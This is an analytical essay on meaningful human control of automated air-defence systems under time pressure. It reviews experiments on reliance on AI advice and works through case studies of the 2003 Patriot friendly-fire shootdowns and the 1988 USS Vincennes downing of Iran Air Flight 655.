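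Software that identifies a track five seconds sooner gives the crew five more seconds to decide. Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini (2026), in *Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem*, doubt that faster software saves time overall in nuclear early warning, because officers must spend time verifying its output, and opaque software takes longer to verify. The same could happen on a ship, but only if the crew feels obliged to check results it used to accept, or if the new software is harder to check than the old.

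### What the crew loses when time is short

Suppose calling an aircraft on the radio and waiting for a reply takes 20 seconds, asking another ship takes 15, and looking back over the track's history takes 10. A crew with 50 seconds can do all three in turn. A crew with 13 seconds only has time to check the history, which is the least independent check because it comes from the same sensor as the system's recommendation. A large crew can do several checks at once, but people tend to consult each other less when they are hurried. *Aligning Human-Agent Teamwork Plans With Human Factors in Time-Critical Decision Making* (Neerincx, van der Mijn and Barnhoorn, 2026), a review of research on human-machine teams, concludes that groups under time pressure aim for quick agreement instead of comparing the alternatives systematically.

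Time pressure also gives the crew less chance to find out why the system disagrees. If an officer learns that the system flagged a track only because there was no IFF response, the officer may know of a harmless reason and resolve the disagreement at once. But an officer with time to read only the word "hostile" can't tell what the disagreement is about.

Time pressure strengthens whichever interpretation came first. Neerincx and colleagues report that people under stress consider fewer alternatives, commit more strongly to their initial choice, and may decide on less evidence. This often favours the system, whose label the officer usually sees first. But an officer who has been expecting an attack all morning may already have an interpretation, and a short deadline could lead them to keep it even when the display correctly contradicts it. The review adds that experienced people often develop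 shortcuts that work well under pressure, so fast judgements aren't necessarily poor.

Finally, if the crew hasn't responded when time runs out, the system holds fire in approval mode and shoots in veto mode. The better default is whatever the crew should do on the evidence it has at that moment. In the earlier example of a track that the system flags and the officer judges friendly, the default should be to hold fire if 1 track in 50 is hostile and to shoot if 1 in 10 is. The crew can't easily change the default in the middle of an argument, which is one reason commanders set rules for automatic fire in advance for each type of target.

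Veto mode can also leave the crew less time than the budget allows. If the software fires as soon as a track meets the conditions for firing, the crew can veto only between the alert and the launch, even if the ship could safely have waited another 40 seconds. The crew gets those seconds only if somebody has programmed the system to wait.

### When waiting is worth it

Waiting for more evidence makes sense if the evidence could change the decision and the delay does less harm than the mistakes it prevents. In the example where 1 track in 10 is hostile, about 47 of every 100 disputed tracks are hostile and 53 are friendly. Because a missed threat is five times as bad as a wrong shot, firing at all 100 is better than holding fire on all 100, but it means 53 wrong shots.

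Now suppose the crew calls each aircraft first and fires only at those that don't give a convincing reply. If 80% of the friendly aircraft and 2% of the hostile ones reply convincingly, the crew spares about 42 friendly aircraft and lets about one hostile aircraft through. This reduces the total harm from 53 wrong shots to the equivalent of 15 or 16. Calling first is worthwhile as long as the delay lets through no more than seven of the other 46 hostile aircraft.

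Whether the crew should make the call may depend on how much they need a second shot, if the call uses up the time reserved for it. If each interceptor hits 90% of the time, relying on a single shot lets about four more hostile tracks through, and the crew should still make the call. At a 70% hit rate, about ten more get through, and the crew should fire at once. A crew with less reliable interceptors therefore has less time to resolve doubts, even against the same missile.

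Waiting for an answer is pointless if no likely answer would change the decision. If 1 track in 10 is hostile and the officer and the system both call a track hostile, the chance that they are right is about 98%. A convincing radio reply would lower it only to 53%, still far above the threshold for firing, so on these numbers the crew would fire regardless of the reply. Few commanders would shoot at an aircraft that had just answered convincingly, which suggests that they consider a wrong shot worse than the example assumes, or that they doubt the two judgements were independent.

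More time with the same sensor helps answer only some questions. A few more radar sweeps can show whether an aircraft is descending, but they won't expose a faulty height reading.

The source of the deadline also matters. Amoroso and colleagues separate an inherent shortage of time, such as the half hour or less between a nuclear missile's launch and its impact, from a shortage that commanders create by pressing their staff to keep up with the software. An air-defence crew can't slow an incoming missile, but waiting may do almost no harm if the deadline exists only because headquarters wants quicker decisions.

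### Experiments with deadlines

Studies conflict on how deadlines affect people's use of automated advice. *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Buçinca and colleagues, 2023) reports the clearest increase in reliance. Volunteers solved logic puzzles in which they chose a medicine for a sick alien. An automated adviser recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, a second-best one 20% of the time and a wrong one 20% of the time. In the second of two experiments, 316 people worked for 20 minutes, some with an on-screen clock showing a recommended limit of 60 seconds per puzzle.

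| | Score without clocks | Score with clocks | Followed bad advice without clocks | Followed bad advice with clocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No advice | 66% | 51% | – | – |
| Advice shown first | 77% | 74% | 41% | 59% |
| Advice shown after the person's own answer | 79% | 76% | 36% | 44% |

"Bad advice" here includes the second-best medicine, which earned half marks. People who saw the advice first followed bad advice much more often under time pressure, yet their scores hardly fell. People without advice did far worse when hurried. Because time pressure had made the volunteers' own reasoning less reliable, it made sense for them to rely more on the adviser, so automation bias doesn't explain all of the extra reliance.

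Haste can also make an officer's objection weaker evidence that the system is wrong. In the earlier example, the officer recognised 85% of hostile tracks and wrongly called 10% of friendly ones hostile. If haste changes those figures to 70% and 30%, the chance that a disputed track is hostile rises from 14% to 29% when 1 track in 50 is hostile, even though the system is no more accurate than before. The better choice then changes from holding fire to firing. The objection keeps its weight if it rests on something that haste doesn't affect, such as a radio message already received.

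Swaroop and colleagues' first experiment found no significant increase in reliance on advice shown first. Its 159 participants alternated between five-minute blocks with and without a clock, and those who had worked against the clock kept hurrying after it disappeared. If crews do the same, fast drills could teach them to hurry even when they have time to spare.

Time pressure can also make people rely less on AI advice. Cao, Gómez Caballero and Huang (2023), in *How Time Pressure in Different Phases of Decision-Making Influences Human-AI Collaboration*, studied people who answered first and then saw the advice. According to Swaroop and colleagues' summary, shortening the time before the first answer had no consistent effect, while shortening the time to reconsider usually made people rely on the advice less. This fits the idea that deadlines favour the first interpretation, because replacing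 the answer a person starts with takes extra work, whether that answer is their own or the machine's.

Rieger and Manzey (2022) gave volunteers either 4.5 or 9 seconds to inspect X-ray images of luggage. When the advice came first, the shorter limit harmed performance with or without an aid. When people inspected the image before seeing the advice, the shorter limit harmed only those working without an aid. Later papers interpret its findings on reliance differently. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling et al., 2026) cites the experiment as a case of reduced reliance under pressure, while *The Impact of Time Constraints on Moral Decision-Making During Human-AI Interaction* (Salatino, Prével et al., 2025) stresses how many wrong recommendations people accepted. Performance and reliance are different measures, so a fall in one does not establish a rise in the other.

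Rosbach and colleagues tested 28 pathology experts on a task from their own work, estimating the percentage of tumour cells in an image. The experts assessed 20 images, first alone and then, at least two weeks later, with an AI system's estimate. Half the images came with a 10-second countdown. On a scale where 0 means ignoring the system and 1 means adopting its answer, average reliance rose from 0.48 without the countdown to 0.54 with it. The increase was modest, about as large as the difference between adjacent bands of professional experience, with more experienced experts relying less on the system.

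The experts abandoned correct judgements for wrong advice equally often with and without the countdown, in 19 of 280 cases each. An estimate counted as correct if it fell on the right side of a clinical threshold. Their average error in those cases was larger with the countdown, at 28 percentage points instead of 19, but 19 cases are too few to put much weight on the difference. A crew's choice to fire or hold is either right or wrong, so the unchanged frequency may be the more relevant result.

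The military evidence is more limited. Salatino and colleagues had 36 Belgian cadets and officers play drone operators who decided whether to attack, with either 15 or 4 seconds for each decision. They found no effect of the time limit on how often participants attacked. Participants felt slightly less responsible with the shorter limit, rating their responsibility at 71 instead of 73 on a scale from −100 to 100, and having AI advice lowered the rating from 75 to 69. The researchers interpret the lower ratings as support for the idea that pressure leads to overreliance. The ratings are weak evidence for this, because neither they nor the share of attacks shows how often people followed bad advice. Participants who ran out of time moved on to the next scenario, so failing to decide had none of the consequences it has in air defence.

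Salatino and colleagues also describe a more direct test by Tatasciore and Loft (2024), in which people accepted or rejected automated advice about which unmanned vehicle to send on a mission. People given 12 seconds caught fewer of the system's errors than those given 25. In a missile-planning task, Boussemart, Donmez and colleagues found that people used the automation more often under time pressure but did not clearly change how they solved the problem.

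Relying more on an aid can improve performance if people were rejecting good advice. *Automation Dependency Under Time Pressure* reports that people searching for targets in a simulated drone task depended more on an aid when hurried, which improved their performance when the aid was highly reliable. A follow-up, *Human-Automation Performance Under Time Pressure Has Limited Benefits*, describes why. People with enough time tended to ignore a very reliable aid and did worse than the aid alone, whereas hurried people followed it and did at least as well as the aid alone.

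The experiments in which the advice came first are probably the best guide to how an air-defence crew would behave. Based on them, a short deadline is likely to push the crew towards the system's answer.

### How long people need to understand a situation

ARI wants Congress to require at least five seconds between a machine's recommendation to use lethal force and the attack. It argues that people need about three seconds to gain even minimal awareness of a situation, and that their awareness keeps improving until about seven seconds but little after that. *ARI's Minutes to Seconds to Machines Running the Whole Show* acknowledges that this evidence comes from drivers taking over from automated cars, which ARI considers a close civilian parallel.

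In the main study behind the claim, *How much time do drivers need to obtain situation awareness?* (Lu, Coster and de Winter, 2017), 34 people watched animated clips of a three-lane road with four or six other cars in view. The clips lasted between 1 and 20 seconds. After each one, participants placed the cars on a map and marked whether each was slower than, faster than or the same speed as their own. They did not get significantly better at counting the cars after 7 seconds, or at placing them after 12, but their judgement of speed was still improving at 20 seconds. The seven-second figure therefore describes how long it takes to see roughly what is there. The speed result is more worrying for a crew that needs to know whether an aircraft is closing or turning away.

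The three-second figure is even weaker. In a pilot with seven people, three seconds was the shortest viewing time after which anyone felt ready to take over, but the group generally needed about 12 seconds. Feeling ready is also a poor guide, because people in the main study who said they had enough time did not place the cars significantly better than those who said they did not.

In other driving studies, the time drivers needed varied widely with the task. Lu and colleagues mention one in which 7 seconds was enough to avoid a stationary object, and others in which drivers needed 20 or 40 seconds to control the car steadily again. *Minimum time to situation awareness in scenarios involving transfer of control* compared warnings of 4, 6, 8 and 12 seconds, and drivers needed at least 8 seconds to spot a hidden pedestrian hazard as well as they did when driving themselves.

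Some differences between a combat crew and these drivers could shorten the time the crew needs, and others could lengthen it. An alert crew has trained for the task and may have been following a track for minutes before the system recommends firing, so it knows more at the start than a driver looking up from a book. But the crew has to work out what a symbol that the software has placed on a screen stands for, while a driver can recognize a car on sight. Lu and colleagues' participants also made no decisions while they watched, whereas a crew has to understand the track, compare its view with the system's, perhaps ask someone else, and then choose an action it may be unable to reverse. Three to seven seconds is best read as the time needed to take in a simple scene, and settling a disagreement will usually take longer.

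ARI supports its five-second figure with research in which position reports that arrived about ten seconds late made it harder to identify friendly forces. But the harm came from old data, and a crew can keep receiving fresh data while it thinks, so the research does not show that ten seconds of thought is too long.

The proposed rule would exempt defence against incoming munitions, so it would not apply to the missile in the time budget, and commanders could waive it when necessary. The rule would matter more when the target might be a crewed aircraft, because a mistaken shot kills the people on board. Even then, five seconds may not be enough. ARI cites the British Tornado jet that a Patriot unit shot down in 2003, when the operator had less than ten seconds, and concedes that a five-second minimum would not necessarily have saved it.

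## Following a wrong recommendation: Patriot in Iraq, 2003

The Tornado shootdown was the first of three incidents between Patriot batteries and friendly aircraft during the invasion of Iraq in March and April 2003. Patriots shot down the Tornado and later a US Navy F/A-18, killing three aircrew in total. Between those two losses, an American F-16 attacked a Patriot battery. The batteries were there to stop ballistic missiles. According to the Defense Science Board (2005), they had no assigned role against aircraft, though they could defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's signal.

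### The British Tornado

The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the findings of an RAF board of inquiry, which had the aircraft's data recorder and statements from British and American witnesses. Shortly before three in the morning local time on 23 March, the Tornado was returning to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait and had just begun to descend, at about 18,000 feet. A Patriot crew watching for ballistic missiles saw a symbol on their display indicating an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. They interrogated the track by IFF and got no reply. The track now met all the criteria for a hostile missile, and the battery fired.

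The battery fired on its own authority under the self-defence rules. Its communications equipment was still in transit, so it could reach its battalion only by radio relay through a neighbouring battery. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), a US military news report, adds that American investigators found no negligence.

Sources differ on how long the crew had. The RAF board put it at about one minute, while *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) gives less than ten seconds. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory, had read the American inquiry documents, so his figure is hard to dismiss. He and the board may have counted from different moments. The difference matters because a crew can see whether a track changes course in a minute, but hardly in ten seconds.

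The battery's mode is also unclear. Breaking Defense reports that Patriot batteries were in automatic mode at the time. The RAF board's summary does not specify a mode, but it describes a crew that had to decide whether to engage and then launched. The crew therefore accepted the software's classification, either by failing to veto a wrong shot or by approving one.

The criteria for that classification were very broad because they were based on the many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide. A jet descending towards its base could meet them. The board thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on what Iraq was known to have.

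The board judged that a working IFF reply would have prevented the shot. The ground crew had tested the Tornado's encrypted IFF before engine start, and the navigator checked the switches in flight, but the board found no firm evidence that the equipment answered any interrogation during the mission. The most likely cause was a power failure that the cockpit instruments might not have displayed. The Patriot battery had also not loaded the codes for Mode 1, a simpler unencrypted IFF signal that all coalition aircraft used. The board counted the missing codes as a contributory factor, although a power failure could well have disabled Mode 1 too.

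The software had classed the track as a missile partly because the aircraft's broken transponder sent no IFF reply. The crew's own IFF check got no reply for the same reason, so it added less evidence than it seemed to.

The crew could still have tested the classification by waiting. The board found that the software would probably have reclassified the track as the Tornado's flight path changed. But the Army had trained its crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. Its lessons covered generic threats and paid little attention to recognising false alarms.

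### The US F-16

Two days later, a Patriot radar locked on to a US Air Force F-16, and the pilot fired a missile at the battery. Nobody was hurt. *Machine Failing* (2024), a study of how software contributes to military accidents, says the pilot destroyed the battery, while Fox News' *Patriot Missile Problems Caused Friendly Fire Deaths* mentions only a radar.

The Defense Science Board's public summary covers the incident in one sentence, explaining that the pilot believed the battery was an enemy missile system. It does not state the battery's mode, what its crew saw, how long they had or whether anyone had authorised a shot. The F-16 incident is therefore poor evidence about crews following wrong recommendations. The only known decision was made by the pilot, who did not know that the radar below was American.

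*Machine Failing* reports that pilots already feared flying in airspace that Patriots covered because the radars so often locked on to them. UPI (2003) reported that Lieutenant Nathan White, who flew an F/A-18 from the carrier USS Kitty Hawk, named American Patriots as one of his main concerns in his last email home.

### The Navy F/A-18

After the Tornado's loss, commanders wanted an additional check before any launch. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) reports that batteries responded by putting their launchers on standby but leaving the software in automatic engagement mode. The software could still track and select targets, but no missile could launch until someone returned a launcher to ready.

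Just after midnight on 2 April, White was on a bombing mission near Karbala. *Blue On Blue* (Riggs, 2004) gives the most detailed account of what the Patriot crews saw. Robert Riggs, a Texas television reporter, had been embedded with the battalion but left before the shootdown, and he relied on unnamed Army sources for that night. They told him that Echo Battery's display showed a ballistic missile launched from Iraq and predicted to hit the battery. Intelligence officers had warned of chemical missile attacks in that area, so the threat was plausible.

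The same false missile appeared on screens at the battalion's command centre. The Washington Post (2004) reported the official finding that operators there and at two batteries all mistook the jet for an Iraqi missile. *Machine Failing* explains that when Patriot radars stood close together and followed the same aircraft, their pulses could produce false missile tracks. A single source of interference could therefore have misled all three sites.

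The battalion's tactical director then ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." Hawley says the director only wanted to prepare. But the batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, and the software already had a track it was set to engage, so the first available launcher fired. The director either did not know the mode or forgot it under pressure. As the interceptor approached its target, its seeker searched for a missile that did not exist and found White's aircraft instead.

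The new safeguard had a flaw that approval mode would not have had. It had blocked the launch without cancelling the software's decision to launch, so anyone who lifted the block, even as a precaution, was in effect ordering the shot.

A 2019 report by the Center for Naval Analyses, a research organisation that works for the US Navy, instead attributes the mistake to the operator. As cited by Brookings, it says the operator approved the system's recommendation without independently examining the available information. Hawley's version fits the other evidence better. Both Riggs's sources and the official summary quoted in NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* describe an order to bring the battery to launch status, and Riggs's sources say an automated launch followed. According to Riggs, none of the battalion's data recorders was working, so no recording can settle the point.

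The crew could have called up more data on the track, including whether it was flying at the speed of a missile or an aircraft. Riggs's sources say that only seconds remained before the predicted impact, and that the interceptors launched before anyone could check.

About 100 miles to the south, Alpha Battery, in the same battalion, saw its display change the symbol for White's flight leader from an unknown aircraft to a ballistic missile. Alpha had orders to launch, but its officers waited to examine the flight data and held fire. They had more time than Echo because they were further from the front.

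The next day, Echo's own display showed 15 ballistic missiles at once. The battery had lost contact with the command centre and had authority to shoot, but its officers distrusted the system and did not fire. Fifteen at once was implausible. According to official figures in Arms Control Today's *Patriot Scorecard Mixed; PAC-3 Use Limited*, Patriots destroyed nine Iraqi missiles and let six fall because of where they would land, a total of 15 for the whole campaign.

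An Army board later recommended reprimanding the tactical director, reasoning that there was enough evidence to stop the engagement after launch. Hawley thinks the board judged in hindsight, since the crews had done what the Army trained them to do.

### 41,000 flights and nine missiles

Patriot did its main job well. The Defense Science Board counted nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened areas Patriot was defending. Patriots engaged all nine, with eight confirmed successes and one probable success, and none of the missiles caused damage or deaths.

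During the same 30 days, coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, which is where the 4,000-to-1 ratio mentioned earlier comes from. With about 60 batteries operating, there may have been millions of chances to misidentify a friendly aircraft. Because of the base-rate problem, the two friendly aircraft that Patriots shot down were a tiny fraction of the flights but 18% of the engagements by US units (2 of 11, by Hawley's count).

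The Army had prepared for heavier missile attacks than it faced in Iraq. The Board judged that such attacks would require largely automatic operation, with crews who trusted the software. Hawley traces Patriot's automatic mode back to Safeguard, an American system of the 1970s designed to intercept nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where there was little friendly traffic. Patriot operates lower down, among friendly aircraft, and when the Army first fielded it in 1984, it advised crews not to use the automatic mode.

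In the 1991 Gulf War, however, ballistic missiles came too fast for crews to handle each step manually, so they switched to automatic mode, and the Army was convinced afterward that this mode worked. There was already evidence to the contrary. Hawley mentions reports of near misses with friendly aircraft, and *Machine Failing* recounts how a timing error in Patriot's software let through a Scud missile that killed 28 American soldiers at Dhahran. Yet after the war the Army gave Patriot crews less training and assigned less experienced people to them.

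Warnings about particular faults often failed to reach the people who needed them. Operational tests had shown that the software misclassified tracks, and *Machine Failing* notes that the known errors included mistaking aircraft for anti-radiation missiles. Developers had not fully corrected the problem, and the Army had not covered it in operator training. According to an internal Army report quoted by Riggs, a battery in Jordan had seen false missile tracks before the invasion, but nobody told the Patriot units supporting the Marines in Kuwait.

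Echo's battalion had some warning of its own, because its displays had been showing phantom missiles for weeks. Riggs was in its operations centre when an employee of Raytheon, Patriot's manufacturer, burst in shouting at the soldiers not to shoot. The soldiers said they had nearly shot down a Navy F-18. An officer reported the false tracks up the chain of command every day. Raytheon's trainer could not reproduce the tracks for practice. According to Riggs's sources, the symbol on the night of White's death looked more credible than any false track the soldiers had seen.

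Patriot crews could not rely on other units to correct a mistake either. The Defense Science Board found that Patriot, Aegis and the Air Force's radar aircraft lacked the links and software to combine their tracks into one dependable picture. A Patriot battery could be "very much alone". Its closest connection was to its own battalion, and even that connection was sometimes weak.

### Was the crew's approval worth anything?

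Hawley's main conclusion from 35 years of work on Patriot is that an automated system becomes "de facto fully automated" when its crew is poorly trained. He reasons that the software does most of the work while the crew watches for errors, and that people are bad at watching for something that almost never happens. Major General Michael Vane, who asked for Hawley's review of the shootdowns, described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic".

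When a crew must suddenly decide whether to fire, it needs its own understanding of the situation to compare with the software's recommendation, and it needs to know how the software classifies tracks and when those classifications tend to be wrong. According to Hawley, Army training instead emphasised what the Army's own board of inquiry called "rote drills", so crews could carry out a procedure quickly without learning when to doubt it. A crew trained this way approves right and wrong recommendations alike, so requiring its approval is no safer than letting the system fire automatically.

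*Training for Effective Human Supervisory Control of Air and Missile Defense Systems* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2006) defines "positive human control" by how the crew decides whether to shoot. A person must have thought about the decision, so having someone at the controls is not enough.

The RAF board called the crew that shot down the Tornado "fully trained", while the Army board considered Patriot too lethal for crews "trained to such a limited standard". Both can be right if the crew met the Army's standard but that standard was too low.

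Hawley's argument fits the Tornado better than the F/A-18. If his own account of the second shootdown is correct, the battery was actually in automatic mode, so no operator had to approve the shot. Better training might still have saved White if it had taught the tactical director what a "ready" order would do in that mode.

*Machine Failing* doubts that more experienced operators could have reduced the danger much, since Patriot's IFF problems left them little time or information to overrule the software. It puts most of the blame on the Army and Raytheon's development process, in which users tested the system only when it was too late to change the basic design. Hawley makes the same criticism of the process but disagrees about how much a better crew could have done with the equipment it had.

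One way to compare the explanations is to change one factor at a time and ask whether the aircraft would have survived. The answers for the Tornado mostly follow the RAF board's findings. Those for the F/A-18 are more speculative and depend on the assumption that interference created the track.

| What might have been different | Tornado | F/A-18 |
|---|---|---|
| Working IFF | Saved | Probably no difference, because the track was false |
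| Narrower criteria for anti-radiation missiles | Probably saved | No difference, because the software reported a ballistic missile |
| Better contact with other units | More likely to survive | Little difference, because other units reported the same missile |
| Crew waits and examines the track | Probably saved | Possibly saved, if there was time |

IFF failure and overly broad criteria are strong explanations of the Tornado's loss, but neither explains both shootdowns. Patriot misclassified the aircraft in both cases, which explains the wrong recommendations but not why people accepted them.

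The rules of engagement explain part of that in the Tornado's case. They allowed the crew to fire in self-defence but, as far as the board's summary indicates, did not oblige them to. To hold fire, though, the crew would have had to risk their lives on the display being wrong, with no wider picture of the airspace and after being trained to trust the system. The board criticised the rules for giving too little protection to a misclassified friendly aircraft. Tighter rules might have made the crew look again, although the standby order was meant to do the same and did not prevent White's death.

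Of the changes in the table, only waiting to examine the track might have helped in both cases, which supports Hawley's emphasis on the crew. But Alpha held fire on 2 April and Echo on 3 April without any new training. Alpha had more time, and Echo had an absurd display and a recent reason to distrust it. A specific warning about false tracks, with permission to wait, might have achieved some of what Hawley expects from longer training. It would not have been enough by itself, since Echo's battalion knew about false tracks and the system still fired on one before anyone had checked it.

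### What the Army changed afterwards

Hawley reports that the Air Force, which had operational control of the batteries, responded to White's death by immediately withdrawing their authority to fire, even in self-defence. They could engage only when the Air Force specifically authorised it, which is often impractical against a ballistic missile. The restriction protected friendly aircraft by largely taking Patriot out of the war. Patriots fired no more missiles in the campaign, and fortunately there were no more Iraqi ballistic missiles to stop. Similar restrictions were still in force when Hawley wrote in 2017.

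The Defense Science Board recommended giving operators more control, repairing the encrypted IFF and improving the shared picture of the airspace. It also wanted safe return corridors for aircraft and training scenarios with "unbriefed surprises". The head of RAF Strike Command called for an IFF check after every take-off and a cockpit warning for every kind of IFF failure.

The Army revised Patriot's software and tried a larger, battalion-level command post, the Fire Coordination Center, so that the decision would no longer be left to two people in a van. The new post resembled the combat information centre of an Aegis cruiser. In a 2006 test, friendly-fire engagements like those of 2003 were still "all-too-frequent", in Hawley's words. The soldiers had completed their preparatory training without reaching the required performance, so the test was a poor measure of whether the new command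 post helped.

By 2017, Hawley could cite real improvements. The Army had accepted that the system was sometimes wrong and had added oversight of firing decisions. Trainees practised incidents like those of 2003 and learned how to question a classification. But courses were not much longer, and soldiers still moved to other jobs before they became proficient. Crews still made the same kinds of error in tests that departed from the script. Raytheon was also redesigning the operators' display, and Defense News' *Raytheon's new Patriot missile software is more first-person shooter, less 'Pong'* (2018) described the redesign as the display's first new look in decades.

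The Army also changed when Patriot may fire automatically. A later manual quoted by Brookings allows crews to engage aircraft, helicopters and cruise missiles only in manual mode, in which a person decides whether to fire. Crews may still use automatic mode against ballistic and anti-radiation missiles, and typically do. The manual-only rule therefore protects a friendly jet only if the software recognises it as an aircraft. It would not have covered either jet in 2003, when the software classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile and reported a ballistic missile where White was flying.

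## Acting against correct information: USS Vincennes, 1988, and USS Gettysburg, 2024

In the Patriot shootdowns of 2003, people acted on the software's errors. In 1988, the crew of the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people aboard, while the ship's Aegis system was recording the airliner's flight correctly. In December 2024, another Aegis cruiser, USS Gettysburg, shot down an American jet that a display elsewhere in its group of ships marked as friendly.

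The main record of the Vincennes case is the official American investigation, Fogarty (1988), *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655*. Rear Admiral William Fogarty had voice recordings, testimony and the ship's Aegis tapes, which logged the aircraft's movements second by second and many of the operators' button presses. The tapes did not log what the captain and the two senior officers beside him had on their consoles, and Fogarty did not have the airliner's flight recorder.

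### Seven minutes over the Strait of Hormuz

On the morning of 3 July 1988, the Vincennes was in a gun battle with small Iranian boats, after one group had fired at its helicopter. One of the ship's two guns jammed. The ship turned hard at 30 knots to keep the other gun pointed at the boats, and books and loose equipment fell off the desks in the combat information centre, where the crew directs the fighting.

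The crew also had reasons to expect an attack from the air. Iran had just moved F-14 fighters to Bandar Abbas, a joint military and civilian airport, and commanders had warned of Iranian action around the 4 July holiday. Iranian fighters had taken off from there during a battle with American ships in April. After an Iraqi aircraft attacked the frigate USS Stark by mistake in 1987, the Navy had also reminded captains that they did not have to wait to be shot at before firing.

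Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas for Dubai at 10:17 local time, 27 minutes late. It climbed normally and stayed inside its 20-mile-wide airway, three or four miles from the centre line. Throughout the flight its transponder transmitted code 6760 in Mode III, the IFF mode that airliners use, although military aircraft can use it too.

| Local time | What Aegis recorded | What the crew said or did |
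|---|---|---|
| 10:17 | A new track 47 nautical miles away, at 900 feet, replying in Mode III | Labelled it "unknown assumed enemy", as orders required for every track from Iran |
| 10:19 | About 40 miles, 4,000 feet | Broadcast the first warning |
| 10:20 | 34 miles, 6,160 feet, still only Mode III | Reported a Mode II reply and a possible F-14 |
| 10:21 | 29 miles, 7,000 feet | Told the task force commander that they would fire on an F-14 at 20 miles unless it turned away |
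| 10:22 | 20 miles, about 10,000 feet | Held fire and went on warning the aircraft |
| 10:23 | 16 miles, 11,230 feet | Soon afterwards, began reporting that it was descending |
| 10:24:05 | About 12 miles, over 12,000 feet | The captain turned the firing key |
| 10:24:43 | 8 miles, 13,500 feet | The first missile hit |

The captain, Will Rogers, had permission to fire at 20 miles but waited because the ship had detected no fighter radar. He fired about three minutes and 40 seconds after learning of the aircraft. He did not want it to come much closer than 10 miles, since an F-14 might by then be able to launch a missile at the ship and his own missiles would be less effective. His deadline therefore depended partly on the doubtful identification of the aircraft as an F-14, although he also considered the possibility of a suicide attack by some other aircraft.

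Nobody on the aircraft answered any of the nine radio warnings, five on the military distress frequency and four on the civilian one. The silence counted heavily against the aircraft, but it was poor evidence because it did little to distinguish an airliner from a fighter. The Navy had told arriving ships that neither airliners nor Iranian military aircraft would answer on the military frequency. Fogarty thought the pilot was probably too busy during the climb to monitor the civilian frequency. He also found the warnings ambiguous, because a pilot who heard one addressed to an "unknown aircraft" could not easily tell which aircraft the ship meant.

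The sailors who broadcast the warnings read the aircraft's altitude aloud from their displays, correctly giving 4,000 feet, then 7,000, 9,000 and 10,000. A minute or two later, other members of the crew reported that it was descending.

### What Aegis displayed

Aegis did not identify the aircraft as civilian, although some later accounts say it did. The crew gave the track its first label under a standing order, and an operator then tagged it as an F-14 on one of the large screens. Aegis had a rule loaded for identifying some air tracks automatically, but it applied only to aircraft flying at 1,150 knots or more, about three times the airliner's speed. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, noted in his endorsement of Fogarty's report that nobody had ever advertised Aegis as able to identify the type of aircraft it was tracking.

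Aegis had the aircraft's correct height and speed, and a Mode III reply. The reply was weak evidence of an airliner, because American ships had observed Iranian military aircraft using every IFF mode and sometimes following commercial routes. The speed was also weak evidence, because an Airbus normally climbs at 350 to 370 knots and Iranian F-14s patrolled at 350 to 400 knots. The height readings were the most useful of the three because they showed a steady climb, and an aircraft about to attack a ship would more likely be descending.

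The aircraft's altitude was hard to notice because it appeared as a number in a text readout on individual consoles, along with the track's course, speed, bearing and other data. The large screens in front of the captain could not display it. An operator reading the number had to remember the previous one to know whether the aircraft was climbing. Rogers usually did not use his own readout and relied on operators who he thought could read theirs better.

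The IFF equipment was misleading. The identification supervisor had an indicator for IFF replies, separate from the main track data. He selected the airliner as it left Bandar Abbas and kept it selected for almost 90 seconds. The selection followed the aircraft, but the area the indicator was interrogating stayed in place unless someone moved it by hand. The indicator was therefore still picking up replies from around the airport when it displayed Mode II code 1100, which American intelligence associated with Iranian F-14s. The weather that day was carrying radio signals unusually far, so the reply may have come from a military aircraft on the ground.

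The supervisor, not Aegis, attached the Mode II reply to the airliner's track and announced a possible F-14. When another operator, the tactical information coordinator, interrogated the aircraft again, he got only Mode III. This should have weakened the identification considerably, but the F-14 label stayed. *Time* covered the early leaks from the inquiry under the heading *Blaming men not machines*, which understates the system's part in the error. The crew misread the height, but the Mode II reply was a real signal, and the display did not show that the interrogation had covered the wrong place.

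Aegis did block the launch at first, because an officer had not completed the sequence of commands. The ship needed permission from that officer's console to direct a guidance radar at the target, but the officer kept pressing "engage" when the software was prompting for a choice of weapon. A second operator pressed the button to request permission more than 20 times without success. The block was unrelated to the target's identity, and Aegis had no safeguard that a climbing target would trigger.

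### How an expected attack became an observed one

It was reasonable for the crew to suspect an attack at first, because the aircraft had not left at a scheduled time and was flying towards a battle. An ordinary departure from Bandar Abbas, though, was more likely to be an airliner, since ten civilian flights were due to leave that day and the F-14s there had been flying about one patrol a day. In the previous month, American ships in the region had challenged 150 aircraft, of which 125 were Iranian military and only two were airliners. Crews had challenged only aircraft they already found suspicious, so these figures could easily make airliners seem rarer than they were.

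The Mode II report then turned the suspicion into a belief. According to the endorsement by General George Crist, head of US Central Command, the tactical information coordinator had no doubt that he was tracking an F-14. He reminded his superiors that the aircraft was approaching at every break in the conversation on the ship's internal circuit, eventually shouting. He reported that it was descending, although his own console must have been showing a steady climb.

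A Navy psychiatrist and a Navy physiologist suggested an explanation they called "scenario fulfillment", in which a person convinced of a story may unconsciously discard or distort whatever does not fit it. The coordinator was expecting an attack run, which would normally involve a descent. The explanation is plausible, but the two specialists arrived after the hearings had closed, and nobody could test it against what the coordinator had actually seen.

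Fogarty also offered two simpler explanations. The coordinator may have confused altitude with range on his display, or he may have called out only the range, which was falling, and his listeners took it for altitude. Either would fit the timing of the errors, since the reports were correct until the aircraft was about 15 miles away, when he began giving updates at every opportunity. Expectation could still have played a part, because people waiting for an aircraft to dive are more likely to take a falling number for its altitude. The internal circuit he was using is not on the list of those the ship recorded, so his exact words are lost.

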